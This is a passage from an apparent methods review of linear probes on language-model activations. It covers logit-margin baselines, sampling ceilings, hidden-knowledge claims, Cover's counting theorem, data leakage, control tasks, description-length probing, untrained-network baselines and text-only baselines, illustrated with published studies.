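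When the target is the correct answer, the margin m is informative because it is not guaranteed to be higher for true statements than for false ones. It requires no training, only the model's output scores, so it is a natural baseline. If a probe on an inner layer predicts the correct answer hardly better than m does, almost all the information the probe found is available at the output.

### Sampling limits what any probe can predict

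Chatbots often sample their answers at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. With two possible answers and the usual temperature of 1, the probability of "yes" is σ(m), so a margin of 1.39 gives "yes" a probability of 0.8. The activations fix this probability, and a random draw then picks the word. The best possible prediction is "yes" every time, which is right 80% of the time. Across many prompts, the highest accuracy any probe can reach is

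average of max(p, 1 − p)

where p is the probability of "yes" given the activations. If half of the prompts have p = 0.8 and the other half p = 0.2, the ceiling is 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.80. A probe with those scores would look mediocre although no better one is possible. When the model reasons in text before answering, the sampling of each reasoning token adds to the uncertainty, so the ceiling for a probe at the end of the prompt can be lower still.

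Repeated runs of one prompt have identical activations before the first sampled token, so the probe gives every run the same score and its AUROC among those runs is exactly 0.5. Its AUROC over many prompts can still be high. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect for coding agents. One agent solved one programming task in nine of ten runs and another task in one of ten. A predictor that uses only these success rates has an AUROC of 0.90 over the twenty runs and 0.50 within each task.

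On full benchmarks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that such a predictor reached an overall AUROC of up to 0.945, because more than 99.93% of the pairs used to compute it compared different tasks or different models. Their outcome is success, which an agent doesn't choose, but the same arithmetic applies to decisions. A high AUROC over many prompts shows that a probe can identify which prompts tend to lead to "yes", but researchers need repeated runs of the same prompt to test whether it can predict the decision in a particular run. Greedy decoding avoids the issue because the prompt then determines the decision.

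### A model that answers YES 1,200 times

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) separate the model's decision from the correct answer most sharply, in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They gave models a numbered list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked them to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. The 600 problems came from 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 subject areas. Each problem appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a foil, a conclusion made invalid by a single change of meaning. Most foils reversed a negation, and others exchanged names or swapped parts of the sentence.

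Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million weights, answered YES to all 1,200 and to another 503 foils that the researchers had generated by fixed rules. Its accuracy on the balanced set was exactly 50%. Yet a linear probe on its activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8%. The researchers trained the probe on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, rotating through all 30, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a structure.

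The probe's labels record the correct answer, although Villuri and colleagues say the probe reads the model's "verdict". The model's decision was YES in every case, so a probe for that decision would have only one class, and its AUROC would be undefined.

Some of the probe's score reflects the third target, a property of the input. When the researchers removed the premises and left only the candidate conclusion, a probe still scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 for the matching probe with premises. No one can check a deduction without its premises, so this part of the signal must come from how plausible the candidate sounds by itself. The probe without premises scored 0.933 on negated conclusions, but only 0.592 on foils that used the same words as the true conclusion with the roles exchanged. The probe with premises scored 0.915 on these role swaps, which is the best evidence that the activations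 reflect the logic of the problem.

### One threshold explains most of the failure

Without any training, the model's YES–NO logit margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. But every margin was positive, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model always answered YES.

The ranking was good but the threshold was in the wrong place, as in the earlier example of the tool-call probe. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 structures and applied it to the remaining one, again rotating which structure was held out. The fitted threshold averaged 2.93, and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and requires no labelled examples, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions are valid.

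Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The mean margin moved from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and the model's accuracy rose to about 81%. The order of the margins changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between the two conditions, so the examples seem to have helped mainly by shifting the margins relative to the threshold. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%. No threshold on the original margins gives that accuracy, so the reasoning probably added some computation.

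Villuri and colleagues generalise this into three diagnoses for a model whose answers carry no information about what is correct.

| Diagnosis | Probe AUROC | Margin AUROC | What could recover the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high | high | a different threshold |
| Concealed | high | near 0.5 | access to the activations |
| Absent | low | low | nothing that a linear probe can find |

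On the logic problems, Qwen3-0.6B is mainly miscalibrated. Only the gap of 0.076 between the probe and the margin (95% interval 0.057 to 0.096) counts as concealed. "Absent" is a strong word for the last row because the test covers only linear readouts. The paper's summary uses the more cautious term "undetected" for this regime.

### Other prompts and larger models

If the threshold is the problem, accuracy should depend on how far a prompt shifts the margins from zero. The researchers varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options for five models from three families. In the 90 configurations whose answer words had a natural meaning, accuracy fell steadily as the mean margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The models performed at chance when the mean margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero.

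Part of this correlation follows from arithmetic, since a badly placed threshold must lower accuracy whenever the ranking is good. The stability of the ranking is more informative, as each model's margin AUROC varied two to eight times less than its accuracy. Rewording a prompt can therefore change many of a model's decisions while barely changing how well its output scores rank the correct answers. A threshold fitted on one phrasing transferred only partly to another, so it has to be estimated again for each prompt.

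In the other 30 configurations, the model had to answer with arbitrary letters, such as "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one. With one order of the options, Qwen3-4B's margin AUROC was 0.03. The scores distinguished valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly, but in reverse, and moving the threshold can't fix that. None of the three diagnoses describes this case. The researchers attribute the reversal to the model's failure to connect the letters with their assigned meanings.

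Across model sizes, the logic task gave these results:

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Margin AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

Accuracy on free answers drops at 8B because the model wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of the 1,200 trials, which count as errors, and not because of the threshold. The forced choice avoids this problem, and its accuracy rises with model size. The probe's advantage over the margin shrinks to 0.010 at 4B and 0.008 at 8B, but these figures are not quite comparable with the smallest model's, because the probe read the answer token in that model and the last prompt token in the larger two.

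The 4B model also provides real examples of case D in the first table. On the 82 conclusions that the model judged wrongly, the probe gave the correct answer 63.4% of the time. Since there are only two possible answers, it matched the model's decision on the other 36.6%. The probe therefore predicts the correct answer only moderately well when the model is wrong, although its overall accuracy for the correct answer is 95.0%.

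The 0.6B model was already biased towards YES before preference training, which adjusts a model towards responses that people like. Its base version also answered YES almost always, with a mean margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero. The base 4B model had almost no offset.

### Where the diagnosis changes

In a second task, the plausibility of a claim gave no clue to whether it was true. The model read a list of moves on a grid, such as three units left and two units up, and then judged a claim about the final position. Every false position was the true end of some other path, so a probe given only the claim scored 0.500.

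Qwen3-0.6B again always answered YES. On paths of four to six moves, the margin AUROC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so the probe found little hidden knowledge. A method that produced false signs of it would have produced them here. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. Villuri and colleagues describe this as a small version of the logic result, but the probe is 0.204 above chance and the margin only 0.087, so most of the information the probe recovers is missing from the output scores. On these short paths, the model's knowledge is closer to concealed than its outputs are to merely miscalibrated, which limits the general claim that hidden knowledge is mostly present in the logits.

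The researchers also tried the more common design, in which a model writes its own answer and a probe predicts whether that answer is correct. Ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as the probe. For the 4B model, with strict labels from two AI judges, the features had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognise without looking inside the network. A good probe score in this design is therefore weak evidence that the activations contain information beyond these features, although they may. Features of the prompt can explain a score in the same way.

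The paper has considerable limits. Both tasks are synthetic and in English, and the models have at most 8 billion weights. The evidence is correlational because the researchers did not alter activations to move the threshold. A language model wrote the single-edit foils, though the 503 rule-generated ones gave similar results.

### Do models know more than they show?

Many researchers have argued that language models hold correct answers that they fail to give. This argument relies on examples where the probe is right and the model is wrong. On a yes-no question, those are exactly the examples where the probe fails to predict the model's decision, so a probe score can't support both this argument and the claim that the probe predicts the decision for the same prompts.

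Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether the model's own answer was correct, a label that depends on both the model's answer and the right answer. They found the clearest signal at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, a probe on these tokens reached an AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral-7b-instruct, against 0.75 for the best baseline that used the model's output scores. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 0.83 and 0.79. Probes tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on rarely beat the output scores.

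To test whether a probe could find the right answer as well as recognise a wrong one, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose among them. This improved accuracy, by 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of question on which the model was usually wrong or gave many different answers. They compared the probe with greedy decoding, random choice and majority vote, but not with choosing by the model's own output scores, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain required access to the activations.

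*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compares scores computed from a model's activations with scores computed from its output probabilities. It defines a model's knowledge of a fact, under a given scoring method, as the fraction of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct answer scores higher. It calls knowledge hidden if a score computed from the activations does better than every score computed from the output probabilities. One test question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B had two correct and four incorrect candidate answers, which makes eight pairs. The probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five correctly, and a linear probe ranked all eight correctly.

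Across three models and about 1,700 questions, the probe's score was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

A misplaced threshold can't explain these results, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change how the answers to a question are ranked. The gap may instead come from training. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on questions about the same four relations that they tested, such as who wrote a book or married a given person, while the output scores weren't tuned this way. In *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), Liu, Casper and colleagues found that probes were more accurate than the answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. But after they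 fine-tuned GPT2-XL on similar questions, its answers were more accurate than the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 points on two datasets and less accurate by 1.7 points on a third.

The practical gains in Gekhman and colleagues' study were also small. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Choosing the most probable of 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 22.3%, and choosing with the probe raised it to 23.7%, so nearly half of the probe's improvement over greedy decoding did not require the activations. Accuracy with the probe rose to 32.0% when the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates wherever the model had never produced it. This further gain came from selecting answers that the researchers had supplied, which is easier than finding them.

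Experiments without probes also give some support to the hidden-knowledge claim. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that reasoning before answering recovers 40–65% of the facts that a model has encoded but can't recall directly, and at most 20% of facts it hasn't encoded. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) cued models with the first token of the answer, which fixed about 60% of the failures that reasoning could also fix and 27–34% of the others. Models evidently store some facts that they fail to produce when asked directly. But in both experiments the model recovered the answer after receiving or writing extra text, so the results don't show that the correct answer was already linearly decodable when the model gave the wrong one.

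## Has the probe read the network or fitted the data?

A linear probe with more weights than training prompts can usually fit even random labels. Before treating a probe's score as evidence about the network, researchers have to show that the probe couldn't have reached that score just by fitting the data.

### How many labellings can a flat boundary separate?

There are 2ⁿ ways to divide n points into two labelled classes. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover published a count of the ones that a flat boundary can separate. For points in d dimensions, it is

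C(n, d) = 2 × Σ binom(n−1, k), summed over k from 0 to d−1

where binom(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n−1. The points must be in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. The formula covers boundaries through the origin. A probe with an offset b behaves like a boundary through the origin in d + 1 dimensions, because b acts as the weight of an extra coordinate that always equals 1.

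Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. For some separable labellings of the old points, a separating boundary can pass through the new point. Tilting that boundary slightly puts the new point on either side, so each of these labellings produces two separable ones. Every other separable labelling produces one. Forcing a boundary through a given point removes one dimension, so C(n, d−1) of the C(n, d) separable labellings produce two, and C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1).

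The four points of the XOR example provide a small test of the formula. With two numbers per point and an offset, d is 3, so C(4, 3) = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. A straight line can produce 14 of the 16 possible labellings, all except XOR and its reverse.

When n is at most d, the sum includes every possible k and equals 2ⁿ⁻¹, so C(n, d) = 2ⁿ and every labelling is separable. When n = 2d, the sum includes exactly half of a symmetric row of binomial coefficients, so half of all labellings are separable. In high dimensions, the separable fraction falls abruptly around n = 2d. With d = 4,096, the width of Llama 3 8B's activations, about 98% of the labellings of 8,000 points are separable, but only about 1% of the labellings of 8,400 are.

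A set of 1,000 prompts is far below that limit. If their activations are in general position, a linear probe can perfectly separate them by the model's decision, or by whether each prompt has an odd number of letters. Perfect separation of the training set is therefore no evidence that the network encodes either property. The limit rises with the model's width, which complicates comparisons between model sizes.

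In an earlier technical report, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, Cover (1964) called a new point ambiguous if two boundaries that both separate the training points put it in different classes. For random separable labels, the probability of ambiguity is C(n, d) / C(n, d+1). With 1,000 training points in 4,096 dimensions, both counts are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so every new point is ambiguous. Even with 16,384 training points, about a third of new points would be ambiguous.

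Cover left two things out of this calculation. Points of one class may bunch together, and training algorithms tend to put the boundary in the middle of the gap between the classes. Probes that succeed on new prompts depend on both, and their success is informative because random labels would not produce it.

Training accuracy can be just as uninformative for real activations, which may not be in general position. *DIRECTPROBE* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) fitted linear classifiers to word vectors from five language models to predict 17 parts of speech. Accuracy on the training words was 100% for four of the models and 99.97% for the fifth, so it barely distinguished them.

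### What held-out prompts can't fix

Testing on new prompts removes the benefit of memorising. If the labels are random, a probe that fits its training set perfectly still averages 50% on independent test prompts. Near-duplicates on both sides of the split break that independence and let a probe score well from memory.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests probes on Pythia, a family of open language models. One probe takes a token's row of the output matrix W_U and predicts whether the token belongs to a category such as animals. Because the vocabulary contains variants of the same word, such as "dog" and "Dog", a random split left 37% of the positive test tokens with a variant in the training set.

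They then repeated the experiment with grouped folds, which keep all variants of a word on the same side of the split. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, fell modestly, from a median of 0.874 across 35 categories to 0.841. But one category, whose 24 tokens came from only 14 words, stayed at 0.500 throughout training, so its whole score on the random split had come from variants.

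The right group to hold out depends on the claim. For a probe of refusals, a group might be all paraphrases of one request. If the claim is that the probe works for new topics, each topic has to be a group, just as Villuri and colleagues held out whole logical structures.

A permutation test asks whether a score could have arisen by chance. The researcher shuffles the labels, retrains and retests the probe, and repeats this many times. The p-value is

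p = (1 + number of shuffled runs that score at least as high) / (1 + number of shuffled runs)

With 20 shuffles, as in He and colleagues' category experiment, p can't be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048.

A permutation test does not detect leakage between training and test data if it shuffles the labels of variants such as "dog" and "Dog" separately. One variant's label then no longer helps to predict the other's, so the duplicates raise the real probe's score but not the scores of the shuffled probes. On the random split, all 35 categories beat the 95th percentile of their shuffled controls by step 1,000, including the one whose score came entirely from variants. A shuffle that gave all variants of a word the same new label would have preserved the leak in the controls and exposed the problem.

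A related error is to treat activations from the same text as independent samples. Suppose a researcher takes 100 tokens from each of ten conversations, and the model refuses in five of them. The dataset has 1,000 activations but only ten decisions. If the probe is 60% accurate and its errors are independent, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or 1.5 percentage points. If the probe gets all the tokens of a conversation right or all of them wrong, the sample size is effectively ten and the standard error is 15.5 points. Resampling whole conversations gives a more accurate error bar than resampling tokens.

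All tokens from a conversation should also be in the same fold. Otherwise, the probe can use the topic to identify the conversation and output the label it learned in training. He et al. acknowledge that in one of their smaller experiments, positions from the same block of 2,048 tokens could appear in both the training and test folds.

Even with clean splits, a probe can score well by chance on a small test set. For 60% accuracy on 100 independent prompts, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. A probe that guesses gets at least 60 out of 100 right about 2.8% of the time. If a researcher tests one such probe at each of 32 layers and reports the best, the chance that it gets at least 60 right is about 60%, assuming errors are independent across layers. Probes at neighbouring layers tend to make the same errors, so the real chance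 is lower, but still well above 2.8%.

Choosing the regularisation strength by its test score has the same effect, because the probe's fit then depends partly on the test data. Researchers usually avoid this by choosing the strength through a second round of cross-validation inside the training set. In their category experiment, He and colleagues chose among three strengths this way, retrained the probe on the full training set and evaluated it once on the held-out tokens. A researcher who picks the best layer, token position or threshold needs to make that choice inside the training set too.

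### Labels that only a memory could learn

In 2019 the best-known control for probes measured how well they could do by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. They then built a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeping it the same in every sentence, so every "cat" in the data might be labelled an adverb. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe can do well on this task by recognising each word and recalling its tag.

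They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These are their results for ELMo's first contextual layer, in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the large nonlinear one added 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so the extra capacity helped almost only with memorising. The linear probe also memorised, learning 71.2% of the random tags.

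Selectivity could also change which layer looked better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer's higher accuracy might come from words being easier to identify there.

Their own figures cast doubt on their claim that only the probe itself could learn a control task. The same linear probe reached 71.2% on random tags in the first layer and 65.2% in the second, so control accuracy also depends on the activations. A probe can recall a word's tag only if the activation identifies the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised this objection after its own method reached 74.48% on random tags. That method would have ranked last on selectivity among those compared, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite.

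Word-level control tasks don't carry over directly to decisions. If each prompt is different and receives its own random label, the probe can't use memorized labels at test time and scores 50% on the control whatever its capacity. A useful control assigns random labels to something that recurs across prompts, such as a template, a topic or a position in the text.

### Should a probe be weak?

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) treated probing as estimating the mutual information between the activations and the label. Subtracting a probe's expected log loss from the initial uncertainty about the label gives a lower bound on that information. A stronger probe has a lower loss and so gives a tighter bound, which is why they rejected the idea that simple probes are better. On this view, asking whether the network encodes a property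 or the probe has learned it is a false choice, because the probe can learn to predict the property only from information in the activations.

They also objected to control tasks. The best solution to one is a lookup table that stores the tag of every training word and guesses the most common tag for new words. Probes that are bad at memorising therefore score higher on selectivity, even though knowing a language involves a lot of memory.

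The argument is correct about the amount of information, but a claim of explicit encoding is about the information's format. Part of what the claim means is that a simple probe can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues themselves proved that the vectors BERT, another early language model, computes for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. They concluded that a perfect probe would reveal facts about the language and nothing about the network. They also conceded that simple probes may show whether later components can easily use the information, and urged researchers to define "ease of extraction".

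Their experiments had the same problem. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. In English, their probes reduced uncertainty about the part of speech from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. In six of eleven languages, BERT appeared to provide no more information than fastText, and in Turkish 0.13 bits less. The true difference can't be negative, because a BERT vector also identifies the word. The probes had too little training data to extract all the information, so even with strong probes, the results partly reflected how easy it was to extract.

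### Charging the probe for what it has to learn

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures ease of extraction in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in the shortest possible message. She sends the first block without a model, using one bit per yes-no label. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send. They then retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process for each remaining block.

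Here is an invented case with eight prompts and two networks. The probabilities are the ones that the probe gives to each actual label.

| Prompts sent | Probe trained on | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | nothing | 0.5 each, 2.00 bits | 0.5 each, 2.00 bits |
| 3–4 | 1–2 | 0.8 each, 0.64 bits | 0.5 each, 2.00 bits |
| 5–8 | 1–4 | 0.95 each, 0.30 bits | 0.7 each, 2.06 bits |
| Total | | 2.94 bits | 6.06 bits |

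If probes trained on all eight prompts are equally accurate for both networks, their accuracy doesn't distinguish the networks. But the code for A is less than half as long as the code for B, because the probe for A found the pattern after two examples. With random labels, the message would take at least eight bits on average, since no probe can predict them better than chance and a confident wrong prediction adds many bits. Usable information, as Xu and colleagues defined it, depends only on the best predictor in a family, while code length also depends on how many examples it takes to find a good one.

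Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's word embeddings, before any context, accuracy was 93.7% for the real tags and 96.3% for the random ones. The code was 173,000 bits long for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe settings, but the code was always shorter for the real ones.

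They call accuracy "wrong" in those cases, which is too harsh. A random tag depends only on the word, whereas the real tag of a word like "love" depends on the sentence, which these embeddings don't include. Accuracy correctly reflects that difference. Code length also shows that the random tags take far more examples to learn, but it still depends on the chosen probe and block sizes, and these probes were not linear. A plot of held-out accuracy against the number of training prompts gives much of the same information.

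### Control tasks in recent work

Researchers still use control tasks, even though ELMo has fallen out of use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the original version, which assigns each word a random part of speech, and Barez and colleagues present selectivity in their 2026 review.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to reasoning models. It copies, or "patches", an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run, and its probes predict whether the patch will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only the activation's position in the reasoning.

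One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so each position keeps its success rate. A probe that had learned only position would score about as well on this control as on the real labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher on the real labels, by a mean AUROC difference of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Shuffling labels across all positions could not have ruled out that the probes had learned only position, because it would also have destroyed the link between position and success.

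### Networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network has random weights, but its activations still depend on the prompt. Its layers mix the input in many arbitrary ways, and some of these mixtures may happen to make a label linearly decodable, as Alain and Bengio saw with digits. To run this baseline for a decision, a researcher passes the same prompts through an untrained copy of the model and trains a probe on the resulting activations to predict what the *trained* model decided.

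A linear probe can score almost as well on an untrained layer as on a trained one. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word embeddings through an untrained layer, and a linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second trained layer. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained layer and 31.4 for the trained one, so the two probes may have reached similar scores in different ways. Voita and Titov made the same comparison on a larger dataset. First-layer accuracy was 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, but encoding the labels took 192,000 bits with trained weights and 294,000 with random ones. In both studies the word embeddings came from the trained model, so the baseline networks were only partly untrained.

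He and colleagues had a cleaner baseline, because Pythia's step-0 checkpoint was saved before any training. They probed the final activation for information needed to complete a sentence, such as whether the subject is singular or plural in "The keys to the cabinet". For Pythia-6.9B, probe accuracy approached 100% by step 512, less than half a percent of the way through training, while the model's accuracy at choosing between "is" and "are" was still at chance.

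They checked this result with four controls. The step-0 probe reached 0.60, and probes trained on shuffled labels stayed below 0.56. A probe that received only the words of the prompt stayed near chance, as did one that received Gaussian noise in place of the activations. The noise control tests whether the classifier and the evaluation can produce a good score from inputs that contain no information about the prompt. This control can't detect near-duplicate prompts, because two similar prompts get unrelated random vectors.

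On other tasks, the step-0 probe changes the conclusion:

| Task | Probe, untrained | Probe, fully trained | Model's own choice, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular or plural verb | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Who receives the object | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Which number is greater | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

In the second task, the model is told that two people went to a store and that one gave the other something, and it has to name the recipient. The probe predicts whether the recipient was the first or the second person mentioned. The prompts come in pairs that contain the same words in a different order, so a classifier that only counts words can't tell the two prompts in a pair apart. The untrained network's random layers preserve information about word order, so a probe on them still reaches 92% accuracy, which a control based on word counts would not have revealed.

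In the number task, a linear probe can score well even if the network does not encode which number is greater. The probe on the trained model is always right, while the model itself picks the greater number only 63% of the time. This gap could suggest hidden knowledge, but a probe on an untrained network, which has not learned to compare numbers, still reaches 86%. The folds kept both orders of each pair together, yet a number such as 84 also appeared in other pairs, usually as the greater number. A linear probe can use the labels to learn a value for each number, then add the first number's value and subtract the second's. He et al. conclude that these results do not show that the model encodes the comparison. Grouping the folds by individual number, so that no test number appears in training, would stop the probe from learning the test numbers' values from the labels.

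## Could the wording of the prompt explain the result?

A probe can succeed on new prompts and outperform both shuffled-label and untrained-network controls while relying only on how the prompts are worded. Activations depend on the prompt, so they carry information about its length, topic and vocabulary. If these properties differ between prompts that lead to different decisions, a probe can use them to predict the decision. In a tool-call dataset, for instance, an empty list of tools almost completely determines the label. An input property that varies with the label in this way is called a confound, or nuisance variable.

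### A dataset that one word gives away

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 prompts, of which a model refuses 500 and answers 500. The word "weapon" appears in 450 of the refused prompts and 50 of the answered ones. A rule that predicts a refusal whenever the word appears, and an answer otherwise, is right 90% of the time without access to the network.

The researcher then trains a linear probe, which scores 92% on held-out prompts. Holding out prompts doesn't expose the confound, because the word is as common among the test refusals as among the training ones. Shuffling the labels doesn't expose it either, because shuffling breaks the link between the word and the label. Here are two very different probes that would both score 92%, with the number of correct predictions in each group.

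| Prompts | Number | Word rule | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word predicts the decision correctly | 900 | 900 | 900 | 828 |
| Word predicts it wrongly | 100 | 0 | 20 | 92 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 920 | 920 |

Probe A nearly always agrees with the word rule. Probe B is equally accurate whether the rule is right or wrong, so the word can't explain its score. Only the 100 exceptions to the rule distinguish the two probes.

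Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found a real case that resembles probe A. They trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, so the labels described the prompts and not the model's decisions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, was 84% to 100% accurate.

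GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content in the prompts while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts correctly. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". But the harmful and harmless training prompts came from different collections, so phrasing was an easy way to tell them apart. The failure therefore shows that these probes relied on wording, but the models may still represent harm.

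### Classifiers that see only the text

A text-only baseline is a classifier that predicts the probe's label from the prompt alone, with the same training and test split. It measures how well the text predicts the label, while the logit margin shows what is already available at the model's output. Which explanations the baseline can rule out depends on the text features it uses.

The simplest feature of a prompt is its length. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 444 programming tasks from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. A linear probe on the last prompt token predicted whether the model's first program would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881. A logistic regression on the prompt's token count reached 0.657, and three nonlinear models of length did no better. Length therefore can't account for most of the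 probe's score, but this baseline doesn't test the effect of the tasks' vocabulary.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tested vocabulary as well. They also predicted success before generation, and compared their probes with a length classifier and a TF-IDF classifier, which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. These are some of their AUROCs:

| Model and task | Linear probe | TF-IDF | Length |
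|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, code | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, code | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B with high reasoning effort, mathematics | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The code tasks came from LiveCodeBench, which Di Cicco also used. Length did about as badly on them as in Di Cicco's study, but word counts came close to the probe for one model and slightly beat it for another. The two studies used different models and definitions of success, so these figures don't apply directly to Di Cicco's results. Still, Di Cicco's probe could plausibly have had a much smaller lead over a word-based baseline than it had over length.

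In mathematics the probe usually had a clearer lead. The exception is Qwen2.5-1.5B, where length did better. Each mathematics figure averages three test sets, one of which has only 30 questions, so chance may have produced some of the odd results.

Word counts ignore word order and treat synonyms as unrelated. A sentence embedding, a single vector that a separate language model computes for a whole text, captures some of what they miss. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings from the E5 model as a baseline, along with two word-based classifiers. Its probes predicted whether a user's request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything in the world.

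On 920 test requests, probes on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters predicted all three properties correctly 92.5% to 94.8% of the time. The text baselines did so 83.3% to 86.0% of the time, and E5 was no better than the best word-based classifier. So a general-purpose summary of the request's meaning, at least the kind E5 computes, was not enough to match the probes.

### Refusal and correctness in the same model

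A text-only baseline can change the conclusion for one target but not another. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Vladimir Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions. Some were about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. The model answered 235 correctly, answered 402 incorrectly and refused 147.

Kazei's probes read the last prompt token and had to compete with the strongest of four text baselines. One used TF-IDF. Another used simple features such as the length of the question and any year it mentions, and the other two added the question's subject and its expected difficulty. The accuracies, in percent, were:

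| Target and questions | Best text baseline | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, all questions | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, before the cutoff | 81.8 | 84.8 | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, obscure questions before the cutoff | 83.0 | 80.5 | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, all such questions | 82.0 | 89.4 | +7.4 |
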